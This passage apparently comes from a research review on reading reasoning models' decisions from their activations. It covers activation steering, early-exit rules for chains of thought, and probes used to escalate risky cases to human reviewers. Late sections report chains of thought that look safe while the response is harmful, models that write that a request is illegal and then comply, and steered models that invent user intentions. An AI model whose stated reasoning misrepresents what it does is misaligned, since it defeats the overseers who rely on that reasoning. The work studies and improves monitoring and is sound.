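The earlier text clearly mattered more, but the test exaggerates the difference. When the researchers changed the later text, they left the solution intact up to the boundary, but when they changed the earlier text, they also removed the later text that might have helped the model recover. Changing half the numbers in the later text changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the later text could still affect the answer.

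Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and chains in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points. Their boundary therefore describes cases where the model needed to reason, unlike many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found early answers.

The boundary is also known only in hindsight. Before the boundary, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes gave a different answer when forced, with an average probability of 0.69, and later abandoned that answer. A forced answer alone therefore doesn't show whether it is provisional, but the model's activations help to distinguish provisional answers from final ones. In GPT-OSS-20B's test chains on the kind of mathematics the probe was trained on, a probe of the activations detected the final answer at the boundary or within about two sentences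 in 92% of chains and signalled too early in 6%. On other tasks, it signalled too early in 3–20% of chains.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same pattern in nine models and seven benchmarks. They used a logit lens, which converts a model's internal activations directly into token probabilities. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer had become probable internally and whether it had appeared in the text. The two agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the model kept writing while the internal probability hardly changed.

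When Li and colleagues replaced the text of such steps, final accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. They also found that the settled answer never changed during these steps, but this is weaker evidence that the steps were unnecessary, because they had selected steps where the internal probability was nearly constant. Their method tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own, so it can't show when a model settles on a mistake.

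Unlike Scalena and colleagues, they found that the benchmark mattered more than the model. Agreement ranged from 0.044 for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task to 0.916 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy benchmark. The two studies measured different things and chose their questions differently, so their findings don't directly contradict each other.

Text that leaves the answer unchanged can still have a purpose. For example, a model might check a hundred answers to find and correct one mistake. Goodfire similarly argues that if only accuracy matters, it may be rational for a model to keep reasoning after it has become confident. Scalena and colleagues add that the later text might help with follow-up questions. Whether to stop the reasoning at this point therefore depends partly on how much computation continuing would take.

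### Steering a decision that is readable before reasoning

Researchers can test whether activations that predict a decision also cause it by changing the activations and seeing whether the decision changes. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this with two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a software tool in response to requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL.

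Just before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The signal weakened about 5% of the way into the reasoning and then recovered. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in more than 80% of cases, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

To steer the models, the researchers averaged the activations at that first position separately for requests that led to a tool call and requests that did not. The difference between the averages gives a direction v, which they added to the model's activations h with a chosen strength α:

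v = mean(tool call) − mean(no tool call)

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. The table shows how often the strongest setting reversed the decision, based on 100 requests per cell.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
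| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect did not come from disturbing the activations in general.

When steering changed the decision, the reasoning often changed to support the new one. One user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want it to use the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning, and they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented a fact, a default value or a user intention.

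The experiment doesn't show that the models had decided before reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model reasoned and when it chose its action. Steering Qwen3-4B was also less effective with reasoning turned off, when it reversed 18% of tool calls and 29% of refusals to call a tool on When2Call. Part of the effect may therefore have come through the reasoning, which wouldn't be necessary if the decision had been fixed beforehand.

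The decisions may also have been easy to predict from the prompt. BFCL, as used here, mixed straightforward requests that an available tool could meet with requests that no available tool could meet. A reader could often tell the two apart before the model began reasoning.

*Why2Speak* (2026) found a very different pattern in a model that has to decide whether to intervene or hold back. When the model didn't reason, a probe could read the decision immediately, with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the text. When it did reason, the probe did little better than the text-based prediction for most of the chain, and its AUROC rose sharply to 0.976 only at the end. So a probe can't always read a yes-or-no decision early in the reasoning, even if it can read the same decision immediately when the model doesn't reason.

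In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five ordinary chat models of up to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. Reasoning helped little on average when the models judged whether a statement contained an anachronism, and a probe predicted the final answer before the reasoning began with an AUROC of at least 0.988. Reasoning helped most on logical deductions, where the probe's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88.

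Steering along the probe's direction often reversed the chat models' answers. One model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player to justify its new answer. Steering had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, even though the probe could read its answers with some success. They also steered every token after the prompt, including the answer itself, so their method has the same timing problem.

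Information that can be read from a model's activations may also be hard to use to control the model. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied how versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B add numbers. Probes could read whether the model needed to carry a 1 to the next column. Dalton then tried to change the carry inside the model and checked whether the written sum changed as arithmetic requires. With one method, the sum changed correctly in 1.6% of 64 test pairs for an early version of the model and 12.5% for the final version. With another method, it never did. The interventions may have targeted the wrong place or form of the information, so the failures don't show that the model doesn't use it.

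### When a predictable answer is a decision

An answer such as 36 for 9 × 4 is predictable even before the model receives the question. A probe that predicts an answer with 95% confidence at the start of the reasoning may show only that the answer was predictable in this way.

To show that the model has already decided by the end of the prompt, researchers would need evidence that its state at that point determines the answer. They could change the activations only at the prompt's last token and see whether the final answer changes. They could also keep the original activations and insert a strong argument for another answer into the reasoning. If the model had already decided, the first change should alter its answer and the second should not. Cox and colleagues suggest moving toward such a test by stopping the steering before the model states its answer.

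Existing experiments support the conclusion that, on easy questions, further reasoning seldom changes the answer once a well-calibrated probe assigns it high probability early on. This often justifies stopping early, but it doesn't show when the model decided or whether the written reasoning is a pretence.

The evidence that a model has not yet decided can be stronger. On Parity, the probe could not predict the answer before the last digit, and the models could not give it without reasoning. Both methods probably failed because the model had not yet worked out the answer. On such tasks, no forecast made before the reasoning can be much better than a guess, whether it comes from the model's words or its activations.

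## Stopping the reasoning when the model is confident

A reasoning model often keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. Early exit stops the chain of thought before its natural end and takes the answer the model then gives. Each stop relies on a prediction that more reasoning would not improve the answer, so the tokens saved and correct answers lost show how good those predictions are.

Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, define the gain in accuracy from continuing after step t as

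U_t = 1[final answer is right] − 1[current answer is right],

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a rule stops 100 chains of thought, and we also let each one run to its end to see what would have happened.

| Answer at the stop | Answer after full reasoning | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

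Stopping gives 83 right answers and continuing gives 92, an average gain of 0.09 from continuing. The rule prevents the model from correcting 12 wrong answers and from spoiling only three right ones. Stopping the five chains that are wrong either way does not reduce accuracy. A good stopping rule therefore has to predict whether more reasoning would correct the answer, which is not quite the same as predicting whether the current answer is right.

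### From a checkpoint to a stop

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a procedure that covers most methods. Its most common form has four steps.

1. The model reasons until it reaches a checkpoint, such as every 64th token or the word "Wait".
2. The software forces a trial answer, using a copy of the text.
3. It computes a score from the trial answer, such as the probability the model gave to it.
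4. If the score is above a threshold, the reasoning stops. Otherwise the software discards the trial answer and the model continues from the checkpoint.

In an example from *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026), Qwen3-32B had to find Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens and reached the right answer, 109. Its trial answers were 99 after 0 and 128 tokens, 112 after 256, 119 after 384, and 109 after 512, 768 and 1,024.

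Stopping at 512 tokens would have cut the reasoning in half without changing the answer. But a rule that stopped as soon as two trial answers agreed would have returned the wrong answer, 99, which is Allen's age now.

### How DEER decides

Yang, Si and colleagues introduced DEER (Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning) in 2025, and later researchers often compare their own methods with it. It requires no training. Its checkpoints are words such as "Wait", where the model is about to check its work or try something else.

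According to *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), DEER takes the highest next-token probability at each of the n tokens of the trial answer and averages them:

C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n) / n.

The reasoning stops if the confidence C exceeds a threshold, which *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets at 0.9. Hosseini and colleagues compute confidence as a geometric mean instead of an ordinary mean, so a single low-probability token lowers it more. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.72, the ordinary mean is 0.907 and the geometric mean is 0.896, so with a threshold of 0.9 the reasoning would stop only if confidence were computed as the ordinary mean.

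This kind of confidence predicts how much further reasoning will help. Hosseini and colleagues examined 480 chains of thought that Nvidia's reasoning model Nemotron-Nano-8B wrote for competition math problems. When the model was more confident, its trial answer was more often right and more often matched its final answer, and further reasoning improved accuracy less. After first reaching a confidence of 0.95, the model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens.

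Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) report in *When Is Thinking Enough?* that DEER's developers found Qwen3 models overconfident and added a second condition for stopping, which requires the model to follow its trial answer with the marker that ends the thinking. When Xiang and colleagues tested each condition alone on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy was lower with the confidence threshold than with the marker. They suggest that models learn in training to produce the marker when they judge an answer to be correct.

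### Why agreement is a poor signal

Another family of methods stops when several trial answers in a row agree. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (September 2026) tested 3,520 such rules, which differed in how many recent answers they compared (from 1 to 30), what share had to agree, how often they checked and how soon they could stop. The researchers recorded complete chains of thought from two models on three sets of mathematics problems, then worked out where each rule would have stopped. They included the tokens in the trial answers when counting how many tokens each rule used.

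They had set three standards in advance. The strictest allowed a loss of one percentage point in accuracy and required saving at least 10% of tokens. The most lenient allowed a loss of 3.5 points and required saving 30%. None of the 3,520 rules met any of these standards. DEER met all three, and under the strictest it lost 0.33 points and saved 28.2% of tokens.

One rule stopped the reasoning after 12 matching answers. It saved 32% of tokens, but in 216 of its 2,045 stops it returned an answer that the model later abandoned when allowed to continue. In 155 of these cases the model went on to correct a mistake, in 45 it exchanged one wrong answer for another, and in only 16 did it abandon a right answer. Some imbalance is expected because the models usually ended with the right answer, but stopping early still lost those 155 corrections. Requiring 24 matching answers reduced the share of abandoned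 answers only from 10.6% to 7.0%, and the token saving fell to 13%.

Agreement between trial answers is misleading because asking for one forces the model to name something even if it has no answer yet. When Mo and colleagues asked for trial answers at the same points with two different wordings, the two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% near the end. Successive trial answers also come from the same chain, so they aren't independent evidence and may all repeat one early guess.

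DEER differs from the agreement rules in both the signal it uses and where it checks that signal. Mo and colleagues varied the signal and the checking points separately, looking for the largest saving with a loss of at most one point.

| Signal | Checks at regular intervals | Checks at words such as "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Confidence | 13.9% | 28.3% |

Both changes increased the saving, but the signal mattered more. Checking at better places did not by itself make agreement cheaper in accuracy.

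The figures of 0.2% and 28.3% exaggerate the contrast because they give equal weight to each combination of model and benchmark, even though one benchmark contributed only six problems to the selection set. When Mo and colleagues weighted all problems equally, the best agreement rule within the one-point limit saved 9.1%, just short of the 10% required.

DEER's result also depends on the version. The successful version returned the trial answer as the final answer. A version closer to the original gained 0.8 points on Qwen3-8B while saving 16% of tokens, but lost 4.8 points on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B while saving 20%. The successful version still saved tokens with little change in score on two models not used to choose its thresholds. It gained 0.24 points on one while saving 32%, and lost 0.67 on the other while saving 27%.

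### Beyond mathematics

Nguyen and colleagues compared ten early-exit methods in November 2026, using five reasoning models and eight benchmarks. No method was best in every case. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models with DEER, with full reasoning, and with no reasoning.

| Model | Questions | No reasoning | DEER | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Mathematics and science | 38.1% | 77.3% | 82.4% |
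| GPT-OSS-20B | Programming | 38.5% | 52.8% | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Factual questions | 53.6% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Mathematics and science | 46.9% | 68.6% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Programming | 25.4% | 37.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Factual questions | 52.4% | 46.5% | 56.9% |

On factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B did worse with DEER than with no reasoning, although DEER used more tokens. The losses in mathematics and science were much larger than the 0.33-point loss in the study by Mo and colleagues. The two studies used different models, questions and versions of DEER, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible for the larger losses.

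Confidence scores are especially hard to use on programming problems. The first 20 tokens of a solution are usually imports and a function declaration, and a model can assign high probability to these whether or not it has solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues therefore allowed 100 tokens for each trial programming answer. In a test by Hosseini and colleagues, DEER cut Nemotron's token use by 85% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, but accuracy fell from 44.2% to 17.4%.

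Xiang and colleagues ask the model whether its reasoning is sufficient, instead of having it produce a trial answer. When the reasoning reaches a word such as "Wait", the model receives the question and the reasoning so far in a separate prompt and scores their sufficiency from 0 to 100. The reasoning stops only at a score of 100. On mathematics and science questions, this shortened the output of three Qwen3 models by 29–35%, while average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. On LiveCodeBench, it cut the length by more than half with little loss of accuracy.

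The model was better at judging its reasoning when the reasoning was presented as an outside text. When Xiang and colleagues instead inserted the request into the chain of thought, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.0% to 94.2% and the average length rose from 2,247 to 3,254 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also inserted the request, because this weaker form lets the software reuse earlier computation. Accuracy in mathematics and science then fell from 80.2% to 52.9% for Qwen3.5-4B. That result is a reason for caution about the weaker form, but it doesn't show how well the form that Xiang and colleagues recommend would work.

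Probes can trigger a stop without the model having to write a trial answer, so each check takes very little compute. Zhang and colleagues saved up to 24% of tokens this way, and Boppana and colleagues saved up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. The 80% is less remarkable because the models could often answer MMLU questions correctly without any reasoning. Answering those questions at once would have saved even more tokens, so the probe is useful mainly for identifying them.

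Methods based on activations did poorly in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, who retrained two such methods, TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration, on mathematics problems. On mathematics and science questions, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 45.0% with TERMINATOR and to 66.1% with Thought Calibration. A signal in the activations therefore doesn't guarantee a good stopping rule, even on the kind of problem used for training.

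Better forecasts could in principle save much more. Nguyen and colleagues computed a reference score by choosing for each question, with hindsight, the smallest of twelve token budgets at which the model answered correctly. For GPT-OSS-20B in mathematics and science, this gave 89.4% accuracy, 7 points more than full reasoning, with fewer tokens. But the score overstates what any forecast could achieve, because a question counts as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds, and on yes-or-no questions many of those successes will be lucky guesses.

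Only a small part of the potential gain comes from keeping right answers that the model would later change to wrong ones. When one method stopped at a right answer, later stops on the same chain gave a wrong one in 1–21% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Some of these reversals are due to chance, so Nguyen and colleagues also stopped chains at random points and sampled eight answers at each point. Accuracy fell between an earlier and a later point by an average of only 1.2 percentage points more than chance would explain.

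Forcing a stop can also leave the reasoning unfinished. When Qwen3.5-4B was stopped very early, nearly half of its answers contained words such as "wait" or "actually", a rough sign that it was still reasoning. Another model scored how well the reasoning supported the answer. Among correct answers, the shortened reasoning scored lower than the full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons, so a reader of the shortened reasoning would have less to check the answer against.

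### Limiting the number of lost answers

An operator can't tell from a threshold of 0.9 how many correct answers a service will lose. Dong and colleagues therefore set a limit on the lost-correct risk, the share of all questions that full reasoning would answer correctly but the early exit does not. In the example of 100 chains, this risk is 12%. Accuracy falls by 9 points because the three rescued answers offset part of the loss. The fall in accuracy can never exceed the lost-correct risk.

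To check that a rule stays within a limit α, the operator runs it on n calibration questions with known answers and counts the k answers it loses. The software then computes

p = Pr[Binomial(n, α) ≤ k],

the probability of losing so few answers if the true risk were exactly α. If p is at most 5%, the rule passes. With 100 questions and a limit of 5%, a rule may lose at most one answer, because a rule with a true risk of 5% would lose two or fewer about 12% of the time. With fewer than 59 questions, even a rule that loses none fails.

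Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck, so Dong and colleagues test them in order from the most cautious to the most aggressive and stop at the first failure. They then choose the passing threshold that uses the fewest tokens. This procedure keeps the true risk within the limit with 95% confidence if the calibration questions and the later questions are independent draws from the same distribution.

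The learned rule combines the model's confidence in its trial answer with signals such as agreement and the number of tokens used. It was trained to predict whether stopping would forfeit a right answer that full reasoning would have reached, instead of whether the current answer was right. On MMLU-Pro with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this raised the saving from 7.6% to 23.9% at the same 5% limit. The model got 40% of those questions wrong even with full reasoning, and a rule that stops only when the answer seems right lets many of those chains continue even though they won't reach a right answer.

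Dong and colleagues also tested a fixed budget, which makes no forecast about individual questions. It cuts every chain at one length, chosen to satisfy the same 5% limit. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed budget saved 20.5% of tokens on average, and the learned rule saved 22.7%. On mathematics with free-form answers, the learned rule saved 10–17 points more than the fixed budget with the two Qwen3 models. On MMLU-Pro, it saved 4–14 points less with all four models. A saving measured only against full reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a rule forecasts well.

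Rules that used a single signal, including confidence, did worse. Tested together as one policy, they saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. The timing of the checks may partly explain why DEER succeeded with confidence and these rules did not. Dong and colleagues checked at set token counts instead of at words such as "Wait", and Mo and colleagues found that this alone halved the saving from confidence. The 5% limit also requires a cautious threshold for any signal that is sometimes high when the answer is wrong. A simple classifier using Qwen3-8B's activations saved 14% on MATH-500, compared with 25% for the learned rule and 14% for the fixed budget.

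The guarantee can fail badly when the questions change. Dong and colleagues moved each rule to a different task without adjusting it. The learned rule and the fixed budget each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 such moves, mostly when the new task needed longer reasoning. For example, a learned rule calibrated on grade-school problems with Qwen3-8B lost 21.6% of the questions on MATH-500. When the new task needed shorter reasoning, the rules usually stayed within the limit but saved less than they could have. Recalibrating on the new task brought the average risk below 5% in all 44 cases. However, an operator can detect the problem only by letting the model finish its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers.

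Generating fewer tokens shortens the response time only if the software runs the checks efficiently. Xiang and colleagues found that DEER raised the average time per MATH-500 problem from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, partly because its implementation waited for a whole batch of problems before each check. Dong and colleagues' system reused earlier computation, and its response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens. A customer who pays to resend the text at every check may save no money. When each resent token cost a quarter as much as a generated one, the learned rule with 14 checkpoints was no cheaper than full reasoning for Qwen3-32B on either of two tasks.

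### Stopping without calibration questions

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, try to avoid calibration by letting evidence build up within each chain. The method works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at every step that a signal will be above its recent average. If φ_i is how far the signal is above or below that average at step i, and λ_i is the fraction of wealth staked, the wealth after t steps is

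E_t = (1 + λ₁φ₁) × (1 + λ₂φ₂) × … × (1 + λ_tφ_t).

The software stops the reasoning when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α, which is 10 if α = 0.1. If the gambler bets half the wealth at each step and the signal is always 0.4 above its average, the wealth grows by 20% per step and passes 10 after 13 steps. If the signal has no tendency to exceed its average, the gambler can't expect a profit, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This holds however often the software checks. A second gambler bets that the signal will fall, and if that gambler wins, the software gives up on the problem.

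Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the signal and doesn't cover whether the answer is correct. Their best signal was the number of trial answers in a row that agree, which can rise while the model repeats a wrong guess. Setting α = 0.1 therefore doesn't limit wrong answers to 10%.

The method did slightly better than rules that Lee and colleagues had calibrated on 50 problems. Without the option of giving up, it reached 69.0% accuracy with at most 80% of the tokens, compared with 68.3% for the best calibrated rule. That was still 3.6 points below the 72.6% reached with full reasoning. With at most half the tokens, the method reached 56.7%. Its main advantage was that the same setting worked on new models and datasets, whereas rules calibrated on one model and dataset did much worse on others.

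### Training a model to predict its confidence

Hosseini and colleagues shortened a model's reasoning without a stopping rule. They took the model's chains of thought on 600 competition problems, paused each one just before words such as "Wait", and computed the model's confidence in a trial answer. They then trained the model to state that confidence as a percentage after the words "my confidence in the answer so far is". They trained it only on the percentage, so the training did not reward short reasoning and did not require correct answers.

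Afterwards, the models answered questions normally, without being asked how confident they were. Across mathematics, science and programming, the four models used 10–19% fewer tokens on average. Their average accuracy changed by −0.7 to +1.1 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. DEER saved more tokens on three of the models but lowered their average accuracy by 8 to 20 points.

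The savings appear to depend on the content of the forecast. When Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the percentages among the training examples, Gemma-4-E2B's token use hardly changed and Nemotron's rose by 4%. With the true percentages, token use fell by 12% for Gemma and 10% for Nemotron in the same comparison. Training the models to predict whether the trial answer was right, or how far along the reasoning was, gave smaller or inconsistent savings.

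The models also became better at stating their confidence on problems outside the training set. Before training, Nemotron gave only a few different percentages, and afterwards it used a much wider range. It had learned to state a number that otherwise has to be measured by forcing the model to answer. That number is the model's certainty about its current answer, and the researchers did not check whether it matched how often the model succeeded. They also did not establish how learning to state it shortens the reasoning. An analysis of the text found roughly the same proportions of planning, calculation and checking as before, so the models had not just stopped checking their work.

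## Using forecasts to decide what people should check

Early-exit software acts on forecasts automatically, but people can also use forecasts to decide which of a model's tasks to check. The argument is that reviewers are few, so they should see the cases most likely to go wrong. If possible, they should see them before the model acts, because some actions, such as deletions, may be impossible to undo. Passing a case to a person or a stronger system in this way is called escalation.

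### The arithmetic of escalation

Suppose a model will fail 200 of 1,000 tasks, and reviewers have time to check 200. If they choose at random, they will find about 40 failures. Now suppose a forecast flags half the failures and one in eight of the successes, which is 100 of each. The reviewers can check all 200 flagged tasks, and they find 100 failures. The other 100 failures are among the 800 unchecked tasks.

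*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which deals with teams of AI agents that check one another's work, gives general terms for this calculation. If π is the share of tasks that need correction, r the share of those that the forecast escalates, and f the share of acceptable tasks that it escalates by mistake, the share escalated is

ρ = πr + (1 − π)f = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2.

Screening is cheaper than reviewing everything if a forecast costs less than (1 − ρ) times as much as a review, here 80%. Nearly any forecast is that cheap, but this comparison leaves out the cost of the 100 failures that screening misses.

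The forecast in this example is better than most forecasts that models make about their own programming. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, its two rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.79. GPT-5.2-Codex reached 0.62 when it forecast its success before starting. With that AUROC, the same 200 checks would find about 61 failures, still about 50% more than random checks would find. Agents are overconfident on such tasks, but that does no harm here because reviewers need only the ranking.

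Flagging works less well when failures are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 tasks will fail, the same rates flag five failures and about 124 successes. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in 24 of every 25 flagged cases, and might stop looking carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known failures to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. The earlier example assumed that reviewers catch every failure in the flagged tasks. If they caught 80%, they would find 80 failures instead of 100.

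### Predicting an unsafe response from the reasoning

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tried to predict whether a reasoning model would answer or refuse a harmful request. They used five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, three from the s1.1 series and two distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models' developers had trained them to reason about mathematics and science without further safety training, and the models often complied. The requests came from three benchmarks with 963 prompts in total.

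The researchers split each chain of thought into sentences. After each sentence, they made the model respond immediately, and an automatic judge labelled the response safe or unsafe. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the end of each sentence. For comparison, they gave the reasoning text to people, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and to smaller classifiers.

On 60 test cases with complete chains of thought, the probe did better than seven computer science graduate students and the GPT models, although it had only 100 training examples. Students who had studied those examples did worse than students who hadn't. Interviews suggested that the first group had picked up irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning. One student said that studying all 100 examples properly would have taken 20 hours.

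A model may write that a request is illegal and that it should not help, then help anyway, so the text can mislead. But the probe's advantage depends on the measure. The F1 score combines precision (the share of responses predicted to be safe that were safe) and recall (the share of safe responses that the monitor identified) at one threshold. The area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC) covers all thresholds, so it better measures how well a monitor ranks cases for review. The table gives both scores for one benchmark, StrongReject, with short chains of thought. The text column shows the best score among several classifiers that read the reasoning.

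| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text reader | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe has the higher F1 score for every model, but it ranks responses clearly better for only two of the five. For the Llama model, a text classifier ranks them better. Most of the text readers also had no training on this task, whereas the probe had learned from labelled examples.

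With an F1 score of 69, the probe would still miss many unsafe responses. About 27% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses were safe, so if precision and recall were both 69%, the probe would pass about eight of every 73 unsafe responses as safe.

Those comparisons used the complete chain of thought, so they tested predictions of the response but not of the reasoning. To test forecasts made earlier in the reasoning, Chan and colleagues applied the same probe to unfinished chains. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, and they conclude that a reliable forecast needs about half the chain. Guessing scored 27 in the main comparison, so much of the probe's improvement over guessing came from the request alone.

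Probes trained specifically to look ahead did worse than the probe trained on complete chains. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's stance is largely settled early. The result could also arise if the model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers the requests tested, because its response could then be forecast without any of the reasoning. A harder test would use the prompts on which Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the chain of thought determines refusal.

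### Warnings from the prompt alone

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, forecast a model's behavior before it wrote its first token. They trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model but wrote out its reasoning when prompted to. The probes predicted, among other things, whether the model would refuse, whether it would break a required format and how confident its answer would be.

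To decide when to trust a probe, they turned to conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often a forecast is wrong. It starts with calibration cases whose outcomes are known. Each case gets a score for how badly the probe did, such as 1 minus the probability that the probe gave to the true outcome. With 99 cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th-smallest score. For a new case, the method lists every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold. The new case's true score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so the list includes the true outcome at least 90% of the time. With α as the permitted error rate,

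P(the list contains the true outcome) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds however good or bad the probe is, but a poor probe produces lists that name every outcome and are therefore useless. The guarantee does assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. New topics can break this assumption, and so can attackers who keep rewriting their prompts until one works. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the error rate could be 2% on ordinary requests and 40% on a rare kind that matters more.

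In the first version of their work, Ashok and May used a different rule in practice. They chose the lowest confidence threshold at which 90% of the probe's forecasts on held-out data were right. The system issues a forecast when the probe's confidence is above that threshold and otherwise lets the model write its response.

The theorem does not cover this rule. On multiple-choice questions, the probes issued a forecast in only 37% of cases on average, so they cannot have named the true outcome in 90% of all cases. The rule aims for 90% accuracy among the forecasts it issues, which is what a reviewer would want, but it does not account for chance variation in the held-out sample. Accuracy was as low as 84% in one of the format tests. The binomial test that Dong and colleagues use for early exit would be one way to account for chance variation.

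The probes were confident enough to issue a forecast much more often for some behaviours than for others. They issued one for 83% of prompts in a mixture of malicious and harmless requests, for 44% and 15% in two sets of questions that the model might decline as unanswerable, and for about 4% when predicting the model's low confidence. The 83% is probably so high largely because a reader can often tell from the prompt alone whether a request is malicious.

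The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that an early-warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its training should prevent. A reduction of that size would lower a 30% success rate to 2.7%. This is a strong result for a check that takes almost no compute and runs before the model writes any harmful text. The system's practical value also depends on how many harmless requests it stops, since refusing every request would also prevent all jailbreaks.

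The same probes performed near chance when predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it. Other researchers have predicted success from the prompt more accurately, though mostly by detecting how hard the question is. Someone looking for wrong answers may therefore learn little from the prompt alone except which questions are hard.

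### Readings over the whole chain

A probe can also run at every token, which gives a curve instead of a single score. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, call this curve a probe trajectory. They used trajectories from seven reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters to predict harmful responses and math mistakes.

Probe readings at single tokens were too unstable to use, changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. The researchers therefore pooled the activations, keeping the strongest value so far in each dimension. On harmful responses, the pooled probes had an average AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.72 for probes that read only the last token. Three language models that read the chain of thought scored between 0.66 and 0.88, depending on which model read it and which model wrote it.

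In 3–12% of cases, the chain of thought and the response did not match, for example because the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. A person relying on the chain of thought would misjudge these cases. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of safe responses, the probes caught roughly 40% of them, which is much better than chance but would still let most of them past the monitor.

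Predictions of mathematical errors were almost as good after 5% of the reasoning chain as at the end, whereas predictions of harmful responses kept improving as the model reasoned. The early plateau for mathematics is consistent with the classifier mainly detecting difficulty, as Bulut found for other probes. If so, a reviewer could get the warning early, but it would mean only that the problem is hard, not necessarily that the model's attempt has gone wrong.

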